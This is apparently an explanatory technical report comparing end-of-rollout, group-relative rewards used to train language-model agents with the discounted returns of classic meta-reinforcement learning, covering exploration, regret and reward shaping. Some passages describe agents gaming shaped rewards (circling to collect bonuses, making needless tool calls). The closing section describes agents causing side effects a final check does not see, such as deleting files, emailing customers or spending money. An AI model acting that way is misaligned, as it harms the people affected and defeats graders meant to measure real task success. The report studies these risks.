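# End-of-rollout rewards and group-relative advantages compared with discounted returns in meta-reinforcement learning

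## Two training set-ups and their objectives

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a grader or the environment scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. AI developers use it to turn large language models into agents, which run commands, search the web or edit code over many steps to finish a task. The usual method gives the model a single score when it stops, does not reduce that score for delay, and compares it with the scores of other attempts at the same task.

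Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), an older research programme, used reinforcement learning to produce a learner. Researchers trained a neural network on many related tasks, froze its weights, and found that it still improved at new tasks because it accumulated experience in its memory. Such a network is now called an *in-context learner*. Early meta-RL rewarded the network at many steps and discounted later rewards relative to earlier ones.

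Language-model agents also learn in context. An agent that reads an error message and changes its plan has improved during a single run, with no change to its weights. But its training differs from classic meta-RL in several ways, and it isn't obvious which of them affect the kind of learner it becomes. Finding out requires distinguishing between the objective researchers write down, the quantity their gradient estimator actually increases, and the behavior of the trained model. These can differ, as they already did in 2016.

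### Policy, return and advantage

A *policy* is a rule that maps everything the system has observed so far to probabilities over its next action. For a language model, the network together with a sampling procedure makes up the policy, and each action is a token (a word or a piece of one). A *reward* is a number that scores a step. The *return* from step $t$ adds up the rewards from there on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

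The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts for 0.729. At $\gamma = 1$, it counts for 1 whenever it arrives.

Training runs the policy, looks at what happened, and moves the weights $\theta$ in this direction:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the policy took, and the gradient term is the change in weights that would make that action more likely. The *advantage* $A_t$ sets the sign and size of the update. Both set-ups below use this policy-gradient update, but they use different quantities for $A_t$. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert lists the usual candidates, including the total reward of the run, the return from step $t$ onward, and that return minus a *baseline*.

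A baseline is a reference level subtracted from the return to reduce noise in the update. Suppose every return lies between 10 and 11. Without a baseline, every sampled action gets a push of about +10, and only the small differences between pushes are informative. Subtracting 10.5 gives the better actions a positive push and the worse ones a negative push. Averaged over many samples, the update stays the same as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action being evaluated, because action probabilities sum to 1 and a constant push on all of them therefore cancels out. One common baseline is a *critic*, a learned network that predicts future return from the history so far and so gives a different reference level at each step.

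### Meta-RL: reward over a whole trial

Two groups published nearly the same idea in 2016. Duan, Schulman and colleagues at UC Berkeley and OpenAI wrote *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind wrote *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, call RL² the first landmark among memory-based meta-learners.

RL² trains a recurrent network in *trials*. Each trial begins with a randomly drawn task, such as a maze with its own layout and target position. The network is not given these details and has to discover them by acting. It plays several *episodes* on the same task, each ending in success, failure or a step limit. At every step it receives the current observation, its previous action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Its internal state carries over from step to step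 and from one episode to the next, and resets only when a new trial starts.

Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective as

$$J_{\text{meta}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{HT} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $M$ is the hidden task, $p(M)$ the distribution of tasks, $\tau$ the record of one trial, $H$ the number of episodes and $T$ the number of steps in each. The important part is the upper limit of the sum, which runs straight through the episode boundaries. If a detour in the first episode reveals where the target is and makes the second episode shorter, the detour earns credit for the saving. The weights cannot store the target's position, because it moves from trial to trial. What they can store is a procedure for finding it and then using what memory holds.

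In the maze experiment, the agent received a reward of +1 for reaching the target, −0.04 for each time step and −0.001 for each bump into a wall. The two penalties are *shaped* rewards, extra signals that guide learning before the agent reaches the target. In the best training run, the agent took an average of 52.4 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so the network had evidently learned to reuse what it found. However, it sometimes failed to retain the target's location and searched again, and results varied a lot with the random initialisation.

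Duan and colleagues also tested bandit problems, in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms with unknown payout rates. With 5 arms and 100 pulls, RL² averaged a total reward of 78.7, against 78.3 for the Gittins index, a classical method designed for this problem. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² averaged 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. When they trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins choices directly, it matched them. The network could therefore represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had not found it, which they attribute to the outer training algorithm. The discount may also have contributed. They trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward on the last of 500 pulls adds less than 1% of its value to the return from the first pull, while the final score counts all pulls equally.

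The same mismatch affects Duan and colleagues' claim that maximising their objective is equivalent to minimising cumulative regret, the reward lost over all steps compared with always acting optimally. With a discount below 1, the two are exactly equivalent only if the regret is discounted too.

Wang and colleagues use "episode" for what this report calls a trial, and in their bandit tasks a "trial" is a single pull. They state that training maximises the sum of observed rewards, without mentioning a discount, but their list of settings gives a discount factor for every experiment, either 0.8 or a tuned value. The estimator therefore followed a different objective from the one they state. Their results establish that the learning happened in memory. After 20,000 practice tasks of 100 pulls each, and with its weights frozen, the network lost less reward on new two-armed bandits than Thompson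 sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms, though more than Gittins. These figures average the best 5 of 100 hyperparameter settings. When they removed the previous reward from the network's inputs, performance dropped to chance.

RL² counts reward from the very first step. That is a choice, and Beck and colleagues give a more general form of the objective in which only the episodes from number $K$ onward count:

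$$J_K(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge K} G(\tau_k)\right]$$

with $G(\tau_k)$ the discounted return of episode $k$. At $K = 0$ every episode counts, which gives the RL² case apart from how the discount runs across episodes. With a larger $K$ the learner gets some free practice, during which nothing it does costs anything as long as the later episodes go well, and it can afford riskier exploration. An agent whose only score comes at the end of a long run is in a similar position.

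### Agents: one score per rollout

The standard method for training language-model agents started with mathematics problems. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on a 7-billion-parameter maths model, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO modifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then the usual algorithm for language models, which trains a critic alongside the policy. The critic is typically another model of comparable size, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. It is also hard to train well, because it has to be accurate at every token, while usually only the last token of an answer receives a score. GRPO drops the critic and instead compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same question.

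One update goes as follows.

1. Take a prompt and sample $G$ *rollouts* from the current model. A rollout is one run from the prompt to the point where the model stops. The $G$ rollouts form a *group*.
2. Score each finished rollout with one number $R_i$, in agent training usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is a *terminal outcome reward*.
3. Subtract the average score of the group.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation.
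5. Give the resulting number to every token the model produced in that rollout, and update the weights.

Steps 3 and 4 make up the *group-relative advantage*:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar R$ is the average of the group's $G$ scores and $\sigma_R$ is their standard deviation.

If the first rollout in a group of four succeeds and the others fail, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 and three times 0.0625, which average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful rollout gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73$, and each failure gets $-0.25 / 0.433 = -0.58$. The four advantages sum to zero. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, so the tokens of a mistake that the model later repaired in the successful rollout get +1.73, and the tokens of sensible steps in the failed rollouts get −0.58.

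(In *DeepSeekMath*, the divisor appears only as "std". Code that divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when it computes the variance gets a deviation of 0.5 here, and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5.)

If all four rollouts succeed or all four fail, every difference from the mean is zero and the group contributes no reward signal. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *AgentMath* (2025) does for a maths agent that uses tools.

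The numbers then go into a surrogate objective that GRPO takes over from PPO almost unchanged. Token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes

$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i,\; \bar\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i\big)$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares the token's probability under the weights now being updated with its probability under the weights that produced the rollout, and $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ is the same ratio held within $\varepsilon$ of 1. This clipping switches off the push once the ratio has moved more than $\varepsilon$ in the desired direction. GRPO averages the contributions over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts of the group, and subtracts a penalty for drift away from a reference model, which many later recipes leave out. Papers call the whole expression "the objective". It's better to think of it as machinery for taking a safe step, because the advantages inside it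 are already fixed numbers when the update begins. What the step is meant to increase is simpler:

$$J_{\text{agent}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x, y)\big]$$

the expected score of a rollout $y$ on a prompt $x$. No discount appears. Lambert explains the practice in training from human feedback, where $\gamma = 1$ is the norm: the thing under optimisation is the completion as a whole, so there is little reason to favour its earlier tokens.

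The original experiment used math questions rather than agent tasks. *DeepSeekMath* trained on about 144,000 questions, sampling 64 answers of up to 1,024 tokens for each and scoring them with a learned reward model. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, which contains competition problems. The paper also tested a version with a reward after each reasoning step, but developers adopted the version with one score at the end and extended it from answers of about a page to runs with many tool calls.

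A task in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) illustrates such a run. The user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated city, hotel, attraction or restaurant, and spending limits on meals and tickets that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. The agent has tools for looking up hotels, restaurants and attractions by city. It may make dozens of queries, find that a plan breaks the budget, and start over. At the end it submits an itinerary, and a short program checks whether the constraints hold, which gives a score but doesn't show which query was useful.

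### The two objectives side by side

$J_{\text{agent}}$ is the special case of $J_{\text{meta}}$ in which the whole rollout is one trial, every reward except the last is zero, and $\gamma = 1$. The agentic set-up also has a hidden task, which in the trip example consists of the prices and ratings that the prompt leaves out and the tools reveal. The form of the agentic objective therefore allows learning in context, and where the environment holds facts that the agent has to find out, the objective rewards finding them.

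The recipes still differ in five respects.

| | Classic meta-RL (RL²) | Usual agentic recipe (GRPO) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing of reward | At any step, across several episodes | Once, when the rollout ends |
| Discount | Below 1 | None |
| Baseline | A learned prediction of return, which changes step by step with the history | The average score of the group, the same at every step |
| Rescaling | None by task in the published method | Division by the group's standard deviation |
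| Spread of credit | Each action gets its own advantage, from the rewards that follow it | Every token in the rollout gets the same number |

Only the first two rows concern the objective as written, which determines which behaviour counts as good. Under $J_{\text{meta}}$ with a per-step penalty, every wasted move lowers the learner's return, whereas under $J_{\text{agent}}$ a rollout that succeeds after many wasted moves scores the same as one that succeeds at once.

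The baseline is part of the estimator, and in principle changing it affects how noisy the updates are but not their average direction. Dividing by the standard deviation is also part of the estimator, but the divisor varies from prompt to prompt, so it changes how much each task counts in the total, and the update no longer follows the gradient of $J_{\text{agent}}$ exactly.

The last row mostly follows from the other design decisions. With a single reward at the end and no discount, the return from every token is the same number, $R$. Subtracting a baseline that ignores the history, as GRPO does, therefore gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. PPO with a critic can assign different advantages to different tokens under the same objective, because the critic's prediction changes as the rollout goes well or badly.

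The two set-ups also differ in their data. RL² always gives the agent several episodes on the same hidden task, and the environment resets between episodes while the agent's memory carries over. A typical agentic rollout has one task and one final submission, and whether the agent can fail and retry within the rollout depends on the environment. For example, a coding agent can run the tests, see them fail and edit its code again, but a model answering a maths question without tools gets no outside information and can only reconsider its own reasoning.

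### How typical the recipe is

GRPO is common in research on agents, and *MetaResearcher* (2026), a paper on training agents for web research, calls it a cornerstone of the field. The alternatives it lists mostly modify GRPO. One sorts rollouts into more homogeneous sets before comparing them, another groups them by agent and turn when several agents work together, and a third (GiGPO) adds a second level of comparison within the group. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) also trains a research agent by sampling a group of rollouts for each query and updating on their relative advantages. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with tools, starts from the standard GRPO formula with one rule-based score per trajectory.

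Developers' own reports show more variation, even within a single company.

| System | Timing of reward | Discount | Baseline | Rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *DeepSeekMath*, 2024 | End of answer; per-step version also tested | None in the formula | Group mean | Standard deviation |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) | One score per output | None in the formula | Group mean | Standard deviation |
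| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025 | End of rollout, with length penalty and language-consistency reward | None in the formula | Group mean | None |
| *AgentMath*, 2025 | One score per trajectory | None in the formula | Group mean | Standard deviation |
| *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO*, 2026 | One score per trajectory | None in the formula | Group mean | Standard deviation |
| *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), specialist models | Verifier, tests or a model acting as judge; length penalties by mode | Not restated | Group-based (GRPO) | Not restated |

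Every published version of the GRPO formula subtracts the group mean and omits the discount, but not every version divides by the standard deviation. DeepSeek included that division in 2024, but by December 2025 *DeepSeek-V3.2* used only the reward minus the group mean, still under the name GRPO. Readers of a model report therefore need the advantage formula, not just the phrase "trained with GRPO", to know whether the advantages were rescaled.

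The reward can also take values other than 1 and 0. For reasoning and agent tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* combines a rule-based outcome score with a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. For general tasks, where no program can check the answer, a model grades the response against a rubric written for each prompt. The length penalty restores some of the pressure to finish soon that an undiscounted terminal reward lacks.

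*DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate specialists for domains such as mathematics and coding, using GRPO with settings close to those in DeepSeek's earlier work. For V4, DeepSeek entirely replaced the previous generation's final round of mixed reinforcement learning with *on-policy distillation*, in which the final model generates its own rollouts and training moves its next-token probabilities toward those of more than ten specialists. This stage provides a target at every token, and its loss includes no reward. Terminal rewards still shaped the released model, but only indirectly, through what the specialists had learned from them.

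This evidence comes mostly from DeepSeek. Moonshot (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen), MiniMax and the coding company Cursor (Composer) make their own choices about training agents, which can't be inferred from DeepSeek's reports. Even less is known about the strongest closed models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe their use of reinforcement learning in general terms and don't publish the reward timing, discount, baseline or rescaling used to train their leading agents. Anyone who argues from "GRPO does X" to "frontier agents do X" is therefore making an assumption that outsiders can't currently check.

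## Reward at the end or along the way

When training counts the reward of every step, an agent that tries something uncertain gives up whatever the safe option would have earned. The agent loses no reward by experimenting if only the final result counts, as long as it still has time to finish and the experiment doesn't spoil the result. The timing of reward therefore changes how much exploration is worthwhile, and the size of this effect can be calculated in a problem with just two buttons.

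### Two buttons

An agent gets two presses and can choose either a safe button or an unknown button each time. The safe button succeeds with probability 0.6. The unknown button is equally likely to be good, with a success rate of 0.9, or bad, with a success rate of 0.1, and it stays good or bad for both presses. The agent sees whether each press succeeded.

Suppose it tests the unknown button first. The test succeeds with probability 0.5. After a success, the chance that the button is good is 0.9 by Bayes' rule, so another press would succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After a failure, another press would succeed with probability only 0.18, so the agent should switch to the safe button. The final press therefore succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.71. An agent that starts with the safe button learns nothing, and its final press succeeds with probability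 0.60 at best.

If only the final press earns reward, testing returns 0.71 and playing safe returns 0.60. If both presses earn reward, testing returns $0.5 + 0.71\gamma$ and playing safe returns $0.6 + 0.6\gamma$. Testing earns 0.1 less on the first press and 0.11 more on the second, so it is better only if $\gamma$ exceeds $0.1/0.11 \approx 0.91$. Even with no discount, testing is only slightly better, returning 1.21 compared with 1.20.

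With more presses, a first test is attractive under both rules, but the agent should give up on the unknown button much sooner if every press counts than if only the last one does. With ten presses and no discount, an agent that tests once and then sticks with the better-looking button expects 0.5 + 9 × 0.71 = 6.89 successes, against 6.0 from the safe button alone. If the first test fails and three presses remain, there is still a 10% chance that the unknown button is good, and two successes in a row would raise that chance to 90%. When only the last press counts, the agent should try for them, because doing so raises its final success rate from 0.60 to about 0.62. When every press counts, the attempt loses 0.44 successes on average and gains 0.02 on each later press, so an agent that then settles on one button needs 23 later presses to come out ahead.

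In the version with reward only at the end, the agent still observes the outcome of its test. Similarly, when a test suite fails halfway through a coding agent's run, the output enters the agent's context but has no effect on its score.

The objective $J_K$ counts only the episodes from number $K$ onward, so $K$ sets how much of the early reward is ignored. If $K$ is the last episode, the learner can use all the earlier ones to find out about its task without losing reward. A terminal outcome reward is narrower still, because it counts only the result of the last episode. The same choice comes up when a language model gets several attempts at a task, where training can reward the last attempt or the number of successes. Beck and colleagues point out that even when early episodes don't count, runs in which a risk goes wrong use up resources during training.

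### Simple and cumulative regret

Bandit theory has names for these two ways of keeping score. Let $\mu^*$ be the average payout of the best arm. A learner pulls arm $a_t$ at pull $t$ and, after $n$ pulls, names one arm $\hat a$ as its final choice. Then

$$\text{cumulative regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}), \qquad \text{simple regret} = \mu^* - \mu_{\hat a}.$$

Apart from the discount, the RL² objective minimises cumulative regret. Simple regret depends only on the final choice, not on the pulls before it, much as a terminal outcome reward depends only on what the agent submits.

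Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, illustrate the difference with product tests. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every poor treatment harms a patient, so cumulative regret is the right measure. A company that compares several formulas for a skin cream only needs the formula it finally sells to be good.

A strategy that does well on cumulative regret also does fairly well on simple regret. If the learner names each arm with a probability equal to that arm's share of the pulls, its expected simple regret is exactly its expected cumulative regret divided by $n$. But Bubeck and colleagues proved that the two goals conflict when it comes to the best achievable result. Suppose a strategy guarantees, for any set of success-or-failure arms, an expected cumulative regret of at most a constant times $\varepsilon(n)$.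 Take any three or more arms with different success rates, all below 1, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between the best and the second best. Then there is a constant $D$ and some ordering of these arms for which

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{simple regret}] \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)}.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon(n)$ makes the right-hand side larger, so a tighter guarantee on cumulative regret forces a worse bound on simple regret. The best possible growth rate for cumulative regret is $\ln n$, which gives $e^{-D \ln n} = n^{-D}$, so simple regret can then shrink no faster than a power of $n$. If a learner instead pulls all arms equally often and then names the one with the best average, its simple regret shrinks exponentially, which is much faster.

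The reason is that the strategies differ in how often they pull an arm that looks bad. To keep cumulative regret near $\ln n$, the learner can pull each inferior arm only about $\ln n$ times. If the best arm's early pulls all happen to pay nothing, its record is identical to a worthless arm's, so the learner has to neglect it too and may never discover the mistake. Suppose the best arm succeeds half the time and the learner gives a losing arm $3 \ln n$ pulls. At $n = 1000$, that is about 21 pulls, and the chance that all of them fail is about one in two million. If the learner instead splits 1000 pulls equally among three arms, each arm gets 333, and the chance that all of the best arm's pulls fail is about $10^{-100}$.

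The ordering matters because some strategies are right by luck. A learner that always names the third arm has no simple regret when the third arm happens to be best. The proof uses runs in which the best and worst arms have both given no reward, so the learner can't tell them apart. The learner can't favour both, so swapping them produces a problem that it gets wrong at least half the time.

Bubeck and colleagues stress that this result is for large $n$. With few or moderately many pulls, a strategy designed for low cumulative regret can make the better final choice, because it uses its pulls on plausible arms rather than obviously bad ones. In the worst case over all sets of arms, their bounds for the two approaches are also close, both shrinking roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. An agent that repairs a program may try only four fixes. The theorem gives a reason to expect more testing of unpromising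 options under a terminal reward, but it doesn't show that the effect is large in runs that short.

### Agents that learn not to explore

The results above describe the best behaviour under each objective, which training may fail to find. In the two-button problem with no discount, testing gives a higher summed return only if the agent knows how to use the result. Suppose the agent makes the best final choice in a fraction $q$ of its runs and otherwise presses a random button, which succeeds with probability 0.55. Its final press then succeeds with probability $0.55 + 0.16q$ after a test and $0.55 + 0.05q$ after a safe first press. Testing gains $0.11q$ on the final press and loses 0.1 on the first, so it increases the summed return only if $q$ is above 0.91.

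An untrained agent has a $q$ near zero, so training discourages testing, and without tests the agent gets no practice in using their results. If only the final press earns reward, a test gives an advantage at any $q$ above zero, although the advantage is small at first. A discount makes the problem worse because it shrinks the later gain and shortens the effective horizon, the span of future steps that noticeably affect the return.

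Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found this trap in trained meta-RL agents. They say it requires exploration to lower immediate reward and to be beneficial only when reliable exploitation follows. They tested RL² and two later methods trained on cumulative reward, VariBAD and HyperX. VariBAD adds an explicit estimate of the hidden task, and HyperX adds a novelty bonus that fades to zero during training.

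Norman and Clune's simplest environment is a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The average rewards of the other nine vary around 0 from problem to problem, but the best of them typically averages about 1.5, so finding it is worth some poor pulls. Four of the five RL² training runs ended with an agent that pulled only the first arm and collected exactly 50. Norman and Clune then changed the first arm's reward to 0. No arm gives more than before, yet RL²'s average total rose from 56.1 to 117.9, because trying other arms no longer meant a loss.

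In the second environment, the Dark Treasure Room, the agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid and sees only its own coordinates. The grid hides eight objects, with values drawn uniformly from −4 to 2, which stay in place for ten episodes of nine steps. The first visit to an object yields −1 on average. One in three objects is positive, with an average value of 1, so an agent that returns $n$ times to the positive ones expects $-1 + n/3$ from each new object. Exploration therefore has a positive expected return only if the agent makes more than three return visits. RL² and VariBAD learned to stay almost still. HyperX moved more, but mostly through cells it had already visited.

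The last environment, Ray Maze, has walls, distance sensors and three goal squares. Each goal gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise, and the agent can't tell which before it steps on one. Only the first goal it reaches in an episode counts. A first visit loses 0.4 on average, but the agent can return to a good goal in later episodes. With three episodes left, the expected total is −0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 0.5, so the agent should take the risk. RL² and VariBAD each learned to spin on the spot in all five of their training runs and scored exactly zero.

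| Average total reward | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandit, first arm pays 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 | – | – |
| Bandit, first arm pays 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | – | – |
| Treasure room, values −4 to 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Treasure room, values 0 to 2 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Ray Maze (at most 0.64 possible) | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

First-Explore, Norman and Clune's own method, trains an explore policy and an exploit policy that share all of a transformer except the last layer. The explore policy plays an episode, which is added to the context. The exploit policy then plays one episode with that context and tries to maximize its score. Training imitates exploit episodes that match or beat the best score so far in the trial, and explore episodes that are followed by an improved exploit score. The explore policy's own rewards don't affect its training.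 After training, a search on new environments picks how many episodes to explore before switching to exploitation.

First-Explore differs from the other methods in more than the timing of reward. It learns by imitating selected episodes, uses a transformer, and trained for longer in the treasure room and Ray Maze. It also scored higher in the versions where exploring didn't require giving up reward, so the new timing can't account for the whole gap. Comparing RL² across the two bandit versions gives better evidence, because the method was the same, with settings tuned separately for each version, and only the amount of reward given up by exploring differed. More training doesn't seem to help either. In the treasure room, HyperX performed about the same after ten times as many steps.

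The method has its own timing problem, because it credits each exploratory episode only with the score of the exploit episode right after it. Norman and Clune give the example of someone who explores a plain over four days, starting from the centre each morning. Walking outwards in a spiral reveals as much on the first day as covering one quadrant, but after the spiral the explorer has to cross old ground on every later day. A single reward at the end of the trial would favour the quadrants, but it wouldn't show which of the earlier episodes had helped.

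### Dropping the reward from practice episodes

A simpler remedy is to leave RL² as it is and delete part of the reward. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, call this variant E-RL². They label some episodes of each trial as exploratory and set the rewards from those episodes to zero when they compute the return:

$$R_i = \sum_{j \ge i} \gamma^j r_j\, \chi_j$$

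where $\chi_j$ is 0 for a step in an exploratory episode and 1 otherwise. The network still receives the actual rewards as inputs, so it can learn from them within the trial. If the exploratory episodes come first, this is the objective $J_K$ with $K$ equal to their number, except that the discount runs across the whole trial.

Stadie and colleagues tested E-RL² on Krazy World, a grid game in which colours, tile types and the effects of the controls change from task to task. Some tiles give reward, some kill the agent and some block the way until it finds a key. E-RL² reached the best final score of the four methods they compared. RL² did poorly, and in the runs they examined, its agent found one goal square and then stopped exploring. E-RL² also solved many 20 × 20 mazes, while RL² solved only a few.

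The test setup favored E-RL². Stadie and colleagues let both agents play three episodes on a new task, then reported their scores on the fourth and fifth. E-RL² had been trained on that objective, while RL² had been trained to do well in the first three episodes too. The experiment therefore shows that agents explore more when early reward doesn't count in training, but it doesn't show that E-RL² collects more total reward.

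Norman and Clune make two objections to the method. Removing the early rewards makes it harder to determine during training which exploratory episode made the later success possible, and easy and hard tasks get the same number of unrewarded exploratory episodes. A language-model agent with a terminal reward partly avoids the second problem because it decides when to stop exploring and submit, but the first problem still fully applies.

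### When extra reward is harmless

An undiscounted objective counts a reward the same whenever it arrives, so a penalty of 0.04 at each step gives the same total as one deduction at the end of 0.04 times the number of steps. Timing does matter to an estimator that credits each action only with the rewards that follow it. The question about shaped reward is therefore whether it changes the ranking of possible behaviours or only gives the learner earlier feedback about the same ranking.

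Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. Choose any function $\Phi$, called a *potential*, that assigns a number to each state, for example minus the distance to the goal. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the sum collapses:

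$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent's actions can't affect its starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. An agent that walks in circles earns nothing extra, because it loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other additive reward can make an inferior policy look best.

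Practitioners often miss the condition on the final state. Training commonly cuts runs off at a step limit, and then $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ depends on where the agent ended up. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that maximising the shaped return is then no longer the same as maximising the original one. Setting the potential to zero at every final state restores the guarantee, but all runs that miss the goal then get the same return, however close they came, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes. That work deliberately omits the correction, giving up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning. The classical theorem also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares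 twelve families of methods, many of which revise the extra reward as the learner improves.

In a recipe like GRPO, with $\gamma = 1$ and a potential of zero at the end, the shaping adds the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ to the total reward of every rollout from a given prompt. If training sums each rollout's rewards and subtracts the group average, this term cancels and the shaping has no effect. It can speed up learning only if different steps of a rollout receive different credit.

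An in-context learner's state must also include what it has found out, because that affects the value of its position. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, let the potential depend on the whole history of a trial and proved that the theorem also holds for meta-RL: only shaping of this form is guaranteed to leave the best learning strategy unchanged. In their two-armed bandit example, one arm gives a reward with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.1, and the learner has ten pulls. Untrained learners switch arms too often, so the extra reward depends on how many times the learner has pulled the first arm that gave a reward. Learners improved faster and still reached the optimal strategy when this count was used as a potential, but they settled on a strategy that exploits too much when it was used directly as a bonus. With that bonus, if the worse arm gives the first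 reward, the learner maximizes its total reward, bonus included, by staying with that arm regardless of later results.

Potential-based bonuses don't always help. Lidayan and colleagues also trained agents on Mountain Car, where a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. A direct bonus for distance from the bottom made the car avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the bonus. The potential-based version did no damage, but it didn't help the car learn. The car learned faster with a potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training, which doesn't penalize the car for rolling back.

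Rewards for intermediate progress can go wrong in language-model training for the same reason. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions that language models wrote for tasks with sparse feedback, warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer runs or a delayed ending. Similarly, an agent that earned 0.01 for every successful tool call would have a reason to make calls it didn't need. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate like this, but it can still change which runs score best.

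The step penalty in the RL² maze shows the opposite effect. At a discount of 0.99, a constant potential of 4 gives 0.99 × 4 − 4 = −0.04 on every step, the same penalty that Duan and colleagues used. In a run that never ended, the penalty would therefore not change which policy is best. But runs do end, and a proper potential would have to fall to zero at the end. This would subtract 4 on the last step and cancel the penalty's incentive to finish early. Duan and colleagues left out this deduction because they wanted the agent to finish quickly.

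After 25 steps, the penalty of 0.04 per step cancels the +1 for reaching the target, and the best agent's first successful search took 52.4 steps on average. Leaving aside the discount and the small penalty for hitting walls, such a search returns 1 − 52.4 × 0.04 ≈ −1.1. The agent should still look for the target, since wandering until the limit of 250 steps returns −10. But a ten-step detour to explore in the first episode lowers the return by 0.4, so it is worthwhile only if it saves more than ten steps in the second. If the agent instead earned a single reward for reaching the target in the second episode, it could spend the whole first episode mapping the maze, but it would then have no reason to take the short route as long as it arrived within the limit.

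### Costs that the final check misses

Even with a terminal reward, exploration in real runs can have side effects, and some steps can't be undone. An agent may delete a file, email a customer or spend money while learning how a system works. Whether such a step lowers the training score depends on what the final check covers.

Some damage does affect the final result. Suppose that testing the unknown button breaks the machine with probability $d$, which makes the final press fail. Testing then succeeds with probability $0.71(1-d)$, compared with 0.60 for playing safe, so it is worthwhile only if $d$ is below about 0.15. A terminal reward is enough to teach this kind of caution. If a coding agent corrupts the project it is repairing, it will fail the tests at the end, and training will make the corrupting step less likely. Exploration also uses up steps and context, so an agent close to its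 limit has to weigh another experiment against what it needs to finish the task.

The grader can't detect other kinds of damage. If it only runs a project's tests, the email, the money and a deleted file elsewhere on the machine don't affect the reward. In the trip-planning task from *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the tools only look up hotels, restaurants and attractions, so unlimited queries do no harm. An agent with tools that make bookings could learn just as much by booking and cancelling, and a check on the itinerary alone would give it the same score.

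Norman and Clune acknowledge that penalties for dangerous actions have almost no effect on their explore policy's training, because the policy's own rewards play no part in it. They imagine a robot chef that tries a new recipe in a real kitchen and makes mistakes that endanger people, despite receiving negative rewards for them. They suggest adding a safety penalty to the explore policy's objective, but haven't tested this.

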